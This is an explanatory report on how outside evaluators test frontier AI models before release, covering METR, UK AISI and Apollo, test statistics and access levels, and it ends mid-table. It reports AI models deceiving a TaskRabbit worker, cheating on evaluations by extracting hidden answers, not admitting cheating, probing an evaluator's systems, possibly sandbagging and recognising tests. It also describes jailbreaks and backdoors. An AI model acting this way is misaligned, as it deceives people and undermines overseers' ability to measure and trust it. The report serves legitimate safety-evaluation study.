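# Pre-deployment danger checks: how outside safety evaluators fit into the release of frontier AI models

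## What danger checks are and how outsiders came to run them

A danger check is a pre-release test of whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. Companies run most of these checks themselves, but some also let outsiders run checks or review the company's work. Since 2023, outside involvement has grown from a small experiment into a regular part of releasing the most capable models.

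Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that match or surpass the best in existence when they appear. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Outsiders often test a checkpoint while the developer is still working on the model, so the version they test can differ from the one the public gets. Release means making the model available outside the company, whether in an app, through an API (a connection that lets other people's software send the model requests), or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. The developer's staff may use a model well before its release, which is called internal deployment.

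Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do. Developers train models to refuse some requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and limit who gets access. For testing, they may make a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests, so testers can see what the model can do without its safeguards. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report that includes the model's safety test results.

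### What the checks look for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 illustrates the subjects that danger checks cover. Anthropic assessed separately whether the model could help make known chemical and biological weapons and whether it could help make new ones. It treated the model as able to help with known weapons but not new ones. It saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. It also checked whether the model could automate AI research, which might speed up AI development beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe. Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development that it could attribute to AI, and did not find one. Finally, it judged that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

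Other checks test whether a model could operate autonomously, keeping itself running and acquiring money and computers without human help. Still others look for deception, including sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

Danger checks differ from ordinary quality testing, though the same test can sometimes serve both purposes. A customer wants a high score on a hard programming test, but someone worried about cyberattacks may see the same score as bad news. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Standard benchmarks also leave out much of what matters. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that benchmarks mostly pose short, self-contained problems such as multiple-choice questions, while the danger depends on how a system behaves in real environments.

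The line between danger checks and red teaming is harder to draw, because people use "red teaming" in different ways. Broadly, a red team attacks a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, put the first outside danger check under "expert red teaming". By 2025 OpenAI was using the term more narrowly, for stress tests of particular safeguards. The narrow sense is more useful because it separates the two kinds of test. Red teaming shows whether someone can get past a model's refusals and filters, and a danger check shows how much harm they could then do.

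### Three forms of outside work

An outside evaluator is a person or organization, not employed by the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's own tests. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI divided this work into three types.

In independent testing, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about one of a model's abilities. For GPT-5, in August 2025, outside teams tested how long the model could work unaided, whether it schemed or subverted oversight, whether its plans for laboratory work were feasible, and how well it could attack computer systems. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints, some with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer.

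A methodology review examines the developer's tests instead of the model. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can stop an attacker from training such a model further for a bad purpose after its release, so OpenAI did that training itself to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations other than large developers have the infrastructure to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. Their recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others.

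Reviewers can also reject the developer's argument. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026), an American nonprofit, reviewed that part of the report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR's finding was about the argument, so the risk might still have been low. Reviewers who only read test designs also cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test.

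The remaining form is probing by subject experts, who try the model on problems from their own field. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and let them invent biological scenarios from start to finish. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice or an expert like themselves. Their scores are informed opinion more than measurement, but they cover realistic work that a fixed set of questions would miss. The developer keeps more control than in independent testing because it surveys the experts and draws the overall conclusion itself.

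The developers' industry body has a slightly different scheme. In Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders may confirm the developer's work, test its robustness with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Confirmation includes replication, in which outsiders re-run the developer's own tests to see whether they get the same numbers. OpenAI's scheme has no separate place for that. The Forum regards all such work as a complement to internal testing and not a replacement for it, and in 2025 it could still say that few organisations were able to do it well. Six names recur:

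- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on a computer. Its question, in METR's own description, is whether developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research, a safety lab, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities from the people overseeing it.
- SecureBio works on biological risk and has a test of virology skills that OpenAI uses as a benchmark.
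- Irregular, a security company, assesses how well models can attack computer systems.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's testing body.
- US CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart.

The two government bodies work with developers under their own agreements. Neither they nor the private evaluators can certify a model as safe. UK AISI, set up in November 2023, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a model is safe.

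### The first tests, 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, eventually bringing in more than fifty. Most of them looked for familiar risks such as disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weapons. ARC Evals, the evaluations team of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, examined a less familiar one, whether GPT-4 could survive on its own. The team later became METR.

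The team put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. They tested parts of this by having the model attempt a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, make high-level plans, hide its traces, and hire people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. OpenAI reported that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources.

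In the best-known test, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer. The model came up with the excuse itself, but the test is weaker evidence of autonomy than it sounds. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), drawing on the team's fuller report, points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring someone.

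The ARC team, Kinniment and colleagues, published a more systematic account later in 2023. They defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a model's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy fails and switch to another. They then wrote twelve tasks, all meant to be easier than full autonomous replication and adaptation. The simplest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to steal a real student's Harvard login by phishing. The student had agreed to it, and the testers intercepted the emails.

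Four agents attempted the tasks, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. When a model refused, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue, because the team wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing test, one agent took more than a hundred actions and drafted a personalised invitation from Harvard, but it had researched someone else with the target's name.

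A system that could replicate in the wild should be able to do most of these tasks. These agents could not, so they were far from replicating. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the agents that the team built. Someone who put better software around the same model, or who could train it further, might get it to do more.

The testers had lacked exactly those means. OpenAI gave them several early versions of GPT-4 but no ability to fine-tune, that is, to train the model further on the tasks at hand. It did not give them the version that it released, which had a longer context length (it could take in more text at once) and was in some cases better at solving problems. Both improvements bore on the weaknesses that had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI itself wrote that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final model and fine-tuning by ARC. The later paper did include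 the public version of GPT-4, but by then the release had happened, and its authors still expected fine-tuning to produce substantially more competent agents. I know of no reason to

 doubt the verdict on GPT-4, but the evidence for it in March 2023 was thin.

### From complaint to routine

Little followed for more than a year. In 2024, critics in AI safety circles complained that developers were hardly using outside evaluators. Public evidence suggested that METR had had no special access to unreleased models since the first half of 2023, though many people assumed it had standing access. The critics could find only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access, which they considered minimal. They had at first overlooked some outside testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in which several groups had a checkpoint for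 weeks and could turn its safety filters down or off.

They did not accept red teaming as a substitute. They roughly estimated that an outside red teamer might spend ten hours with a model, while a specialist team brings tests that took thousands of hours to build. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support. One participant's account suggests mundane reasons for the difficulty. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served its models, and the contacts on both sides kept changing. If that is right, the difficulty came mostly from setting things up and would lessen with practice.

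METR's record fits the complaint and shows how things changed afterwards. METR lists twelve evaluations in partnership with developers up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but none between March 2023 and August 2024. The table below also includes three Anthropic models that the list omits.

| Year | METR's evaluations in partnership with developers, by date of publication |
|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude (March) |
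| 2024 | GPT-4o (August), o1-preview (September), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (January), GPT-4.5 (February), Claude 3.7 (April), o3 and o4-mini (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (June), GPT-5.6 Sol (June), Claude Mythos 5.1 (September), Claude Opus 5.5 (September), Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) |

In a partnership, the developer cooperates with the evaluator, but testing may finish after release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, three months before METR's report. METR has also tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without company involvement.

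In 2023 most of the test tasks were too hard for the models, but by June 2026 they were too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, and supplemented this with its own tests. A longer list of evaluations therefore does not necessarily mean more independent testing, because some of the newer ones are closer to a review of the developer's evidence.

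METR has said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on those models consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the release. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation, which governments or other auditors could then use.

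Three years later the position was much the same. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. It wrote that readers should not take the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) also said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or hold back. Anthropic's system card for the same model described external testing as consistent with the company's own determination about AI research. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only Anthropic's could easily think that METR had checked the threshold.

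## How a danger check is run and what its result can show

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone attack a power grid. Testers can't try this on a real grid, so they give the model tasks that resemble parts of an attack, provide the kind of software an attacker might build, and score what it does. How much anyone can learn about power grids from the score depends on the choices the testers make at each step.

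### One check, step by step

The testers begin by naming the harm and tracing a path to it, which the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling. The path runs from something a model can do, such as writing a certain kind of code, to real-world damage, and it includes the person using the model. If that person is a beginner, the test prompts should resemble a beginner's, and the Institute suggests taking them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. If the person is skilled and well funded, the testers have to work harder to get the model to perform at its best, because such an attacker would do the same.

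Testers then choose tasks to stand in for the harm. Cyber testers often use capture the flag, in which they hide a string of letters and numbers (the flag) in a simulated computer system and the model has to break in and find it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the string or does not. But UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a poor score in one area is weak evidence about the rest. Biology is harder to test because nobody wants a model to succeed at making a weapon, even in an experiment. Testers use questions and harmless problems instead, and they need subject experts to check that skill at these corresponds to skill at the dangerous task.

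A human uplift study tests more directly whether a model helps people cause harm, by comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. These studies take a long time and need careful design, so UK AISI uses them to learn what level of model ability is worrying, then watches for that level with quicker automated tests.

The testers also have to decide which version of the model to test. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic tested several checkpoints during training and based its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It used a helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, because the fully trained model refused those tasks. Testers have to choose a harness too, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated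 attempts.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's strongest performance. Testers reword prompts, adjust settings such as temperature (how random the model's word choice is), fine-tune the model, get round its refusals and improve the harness. But if they tune the setup on the same tasks they later score, the model will look better than it is, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and testing.

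A program can check whether a model has captured a flag. Open-ended answers need a marking scheme written by experts. Another language model usually applies it, after the testers have compared its marks with those of human experts. UK AISI also recommends partial credit for reaching milestones. Without it, a model that completes nine of an attack's ten steps scores zero, the same as a model that completes none, and testers get no warning that the next model may succeed.

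After scoring, somebody should read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to check how the model succeeded. A model can find the flag by breaking into the target, as the testers intended, or by finding the answer in a file they forgot to remove, and both are scored as successes.

Finally, the testers or the developer compare the results with a threshold. This takes judgement. Test scores alone did not settle whether Anthropic's Opus 5 met either of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use existing weapons. Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and treated Opus 5 as if it did. The higher threshold is whether the model could replace the few world-leading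 specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. On the automated tests for this, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still placed it below the threshold, because other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field.

UK AISI aims to decide beforehand which results would count as crossing a threshold. It already writes its methods and a draft of the report before it receives the model. This guards against fitting the conclusion to the results and saves time when release is close. Its quick automated tests take a few days. If they find something worrying, it moves to one or two weeks of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks with subject experts and perhaps an uplift study. The quick tests are the weak point, because a danger they miss will never trigger the slower ones.

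### Three claims a test can support

A test can support a claim about what a model can do at its strongest, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a different test setup for each kind of claim.

To measure a model at its strongest, testers should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. The harness matters most on long tasks. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness used compaction, which preserves important information as an interaction grows longer. Testers who left compaction out would have underestimated what an attacker could do with the model.

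To compare models fairly, by contrast, testers hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or small set of harnesses for every model, even if a custom one would help some of them. Otherwise a difference in scores might come from the setup. When METR moved its tests to new software in January 2026, it ran several models on both the old and new systems to see how much the change mattered. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the differences were mostly small, though OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system.

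People testing safeguards have to work the way an attacker would. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round a model's refusals across many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically and kept it going through long interactions. Typing in a few forbidden questions would have supported a much narrower claim. Such results are often easiest to understand as the amount of effort a jailbreak takes. The Institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, according to the UK government's December 2025 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

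People often use evidence for one claim to support another. OpenAI describes METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, as a comparison between models, with a fixed harness suited to that purpose. But METR and others also use it to judge whether a model could automate AI research, which depends on what the model can do at its strongest. If the shared harness suits a model badly, the time horizon may still be a fair comparison but underestimate what the model can do.

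OpenAI's advice on testing is worth considering even though its own models are under test, because most of it would make those models look more dangerous and the reasoning is easy to check. Some of the advice may favor the company, such as its request that outside evaluators run at least a baseline through Codex, its own product.

### Why ruling a danger out is harder than finding one

One genuine success at a task shows that the model can do it. A failure might mean that the model lacks the ability, but it might also mean that the harness was poor, the budget was too small, the task was broken, or the model refused or held back. To rule out the danger, testers have to rule out all of these other explanations for every method that an attacker might try.

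Even without those problems, a run of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If the model has a fixed chance p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. If p were higher, such a run of failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

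If a model fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). To lower that bound to 1%, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. A 10% success rate is high if attempts are cheap, because someone who could try twenty times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs $50 and one in ten works, a success costs $500 on average, which would not stop many criminals.

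The attempts are rarely independent, either. Thirty attempts might be ten at each of three tasks, and if a model fails a task because it lacks one skill, evaluators learn little more from the tenth failure than from the first. In that case the bound should be higher than 10%.

Weak elicitation is a worse problem, because more attempts do not fix it. The bound applies only to the model's success rate with the harness, prompts and budget used in the test. If a model fails all 300 attempts because its harness loses track of what it has already tried, the bound is correctly calculated as 1%, but the same model might succeed 40% of the time with a better harness. A tight bound would then be worse than a loose one, because it would make people more confident that the model cannot do the task.

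Budget alone can change a result considerably. OpenAI's playbook cites UK AISI's tests on a cyber range, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget tested, so the tests did not reach the model's limit. OpenAI sensibly advises calling such a result a lower bound. However, a lower bound on a dangerous ability cannot show that the model is below a threshold, which is usually what the developer wants to know.

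### The time horizon and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a scoring decision. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours, though it may finish them much faster.

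To estimate the horizon, METR measures or guesses how long each task takes a human, runs the model on the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In the standard version, the model's chance of success on a task of human length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With a horizon of 10 hours and b equal to 1, the model would solve 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks.

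The curve is reliable only where there are many tasks on both sides of the halfway point. Of the 228 tasks METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The shortage of long tasks matters little for a weaker model. In November 2025, METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. By March 2026, the same kind of estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model had nearly exhausted the suite. Cotra did not take the specific number literally.

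GPT-5.6 Sol posed another problem because it cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. The estimate depended heavily on whether METR counted these attempts as failures, counted them as successes or threw them out.

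| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range in which METR trusts the suite |

Each method has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure probably makes the estimate too low. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed, which is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

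METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

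The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own tasks contributed little to it. Reasoning from a trend is also least reliable for a model that breaks the trend, which is the kind a danger check most needs to catch. The benchmark scores could reveal such a break, but they came from the developer.

An earlier case was easier to correct. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, OpenAI's term for getting a high score through a shortcut, and the corrected estimate was about 6 hours. That is a large change, but METR could say which estimate it preferred.

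The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in these times, and found that a systematic error could lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the shape of the curve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is therefore better for tracking progress over the years than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a danger threshold.

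Test suites also go out of date quickly. In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, testing a model little more than four months newer requires writing tasks twice as long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were also getting harder to measure.

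### Other ways a score can mislead

More than one evaluator has found models cheating. UK AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, and every model it examined attempted it some of the time. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability.

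Asking the models afterwards whether they cheated does not work well, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the chain of thought helps only in some cases. In 2025, METR reported that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). In AISI's newer tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. AISI now uses both an automated monitor and people who read transcripts. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it can only check for cheating it knows how to spot.

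Contamination also makes scores too high. It happens when the test tasks, or close variants, are in the model's training data, or when the model can look up the answers during the test. A model that has memorised the solution to a hacking puzzle may not be able to solve a new one. Evaluators can use private or newly written tasks, and they can check whether a model can recite details of a task before it attempts the task. Keeping tasks private makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tasks were any good.

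Refusals make scores understate what a model can do. If a model declines half the questions in a biology test and the testers mark those as wrong, the score reflects both its knowledge of biology and how often it refuses. That score may help predict how the released product will behave with an ordinary user, but it is a poor guide to what someone could do after getting round the refusals. OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected. Outside testers who have a helpful-only version of the model can avoid much of the problem.

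Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. A capable model will fail if a file is missing, a service stops working or the answer key is wrong, and a weak model can pass if the project's history contains the solution. Sometimes a broken task also brings out bad behaviour. UK AISI once set up a cyber task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve, and the model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's own test systems. The attempt did no damage, and although the task could not measure hacking skill, it showed the Institute how the model behaved when it could not solve the task.

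### When the model recognises the test

All of these problems are familiar from testing people or software. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more troublesome because the model might then behave differently. It could hide a dangerous ability by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging, or it could behave better than it would in use.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it a reason to do badly. The model understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. OpenAI reports that it still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, and in none of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. The scores therefore can't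 show whether GPT-5.5 has no inclination to sandbag or recognised an honesty test and passed it.

An experiment in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence that awareness of being tested can change behaviour. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the researchers identified features, or patterns of activity inside the model, that they associated with suspecting fake or test material. When they suppressed some of these features, the model was less likely to mention that it was being tested and misbehaved more. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the features may do other things too. By March 2026, awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. Constantin (2026),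 in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had also found awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the reverse of the obvious fear that models behave well in tests and badly in use. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

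A small experiment published the same month suggests the opposite, at least for one model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one environment, and peralice called it very tentative.

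The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. The line in the honeypot revealed both that the model was being tested and that the test was about behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about the purpose makes the difference. If so, it is not enough to count how often a model mentions being tested, as evaluators commonly do. They also need to know what the model thinks the test is for, and they cannot assume that awareness always makes a model look safer.

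They may find this harder to learn from future models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

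One remedy is to build the test from real conversations, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes. The researchers take conversations that people have had with a recent model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each one and let the new model continue from there. The new model has less reason to suspect a test, and the situations come from real use. OpenAI used this method with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it produced many of the observations of misbehaviour in the model's system card, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But few ordinary conversations involve attempts to build a weapon, so the method is better at predicting everyday misbehaviour than at finding the limits of a dangerous ability. Users' conversations are also private, as OpenAI acknowledges, so outside evaluators generally cannot get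 them.

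## What access outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators can run only the tests that their access allows. In early 2025, METR had access to a version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. In the second half of 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and studied internal data. This let them investigate things that prompting a model could not have revealed.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. The distinction is useful because a developer can give evaluators plenty of one and little of another.

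### Access to the model

Evaluators who get no access before release have to test the public product, as any customer could. Its refusals and filters hide some of what the model can do, and request limits may leave evaluators with too few attempts for a reliable result. By the time they find anything dangerous, people are already using the model.

With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts to the model and read its answers before release, but they cannot look inside it. This access becomes much more useful than a customer's if the developer adds earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought or a way to switch off the filters. Evaluators can then compare what the model does with and without its safeguards. The chain of thought also helps them tell real inability from a refusal or from sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped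 METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

Black-box testing can miss problems because nobody can try every prompt. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, so testers who never type that phrase won't see it. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks.

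Grey-box access lets evaluators see part of the model's workings. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Grey-box evaluators can see these probabilities, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). If a model would correctly answer a dangerous question with a one-word answer once in a thousand attempts, evaluators who can only read its answers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the correct one at least once. With access to the probabilities, they could read the 0.1% from a single attempt. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because there are too many correct wordings to add up all their probabilities.

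Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning the model on the evaluators' own data, which the team that tested GPT-4 in 2023 could not do. A model that still fails at a task after fine-tuning is more likely to lack the ability. Fine-tuning access matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves. Evaluators may also see how the developer's filters respond to each prompt, which helps them find weaknesses in the filters.

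White-box access exposes the whole model, so evaluators can read and change its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. They can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also fine-tune the model towards any goal they can write as a formula, and use its gradients, which show how a small change to each internal number would affect the output. Gradients make the search for attack prompts far more efficient, because evaluators no longer have to guess which change to try next.

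In models with public weights, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging that ordinary prompting missed. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model. That may be changing, since in November OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, analyse the internals of its models during training. However, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so this is closer to technical help than to an outside check.

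### Information about the model

Charnock and colleagues sort the information a developer can share into four kinds. Information about training data suggests which dangerous skills the model may have picked up. The deployment set-up, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the model's tools, shows what the model will be able to do after release. The developer's test results help outside evaluators interpret their own. Details of the safeguards show where to attack them.

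Each kind of access can be limited or extensive. For its internal tests, a developer might state only that the outside evaluators' results do not conflict with its own, or it might describe its methods and sample sizes, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Evaluators often need the transcripts to tell whether a model scored poorly because it lacks the ability or because the test was flawed.

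METR got fairly limited access for its evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, and it answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. METR said the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The answers were useful because testing the model could not have supplied some of them, but outsiders often cannot verify what a developer tells them.

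More information does not make up for weak access to the model. Even evaluators with a complete list of the training data would struggle to find a backdoor by prompting. Information is also of little use without time to read it. Deeper access can partly make up for a shortage of time, because log-probabilities give precise results from fewer attempts.

### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

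| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
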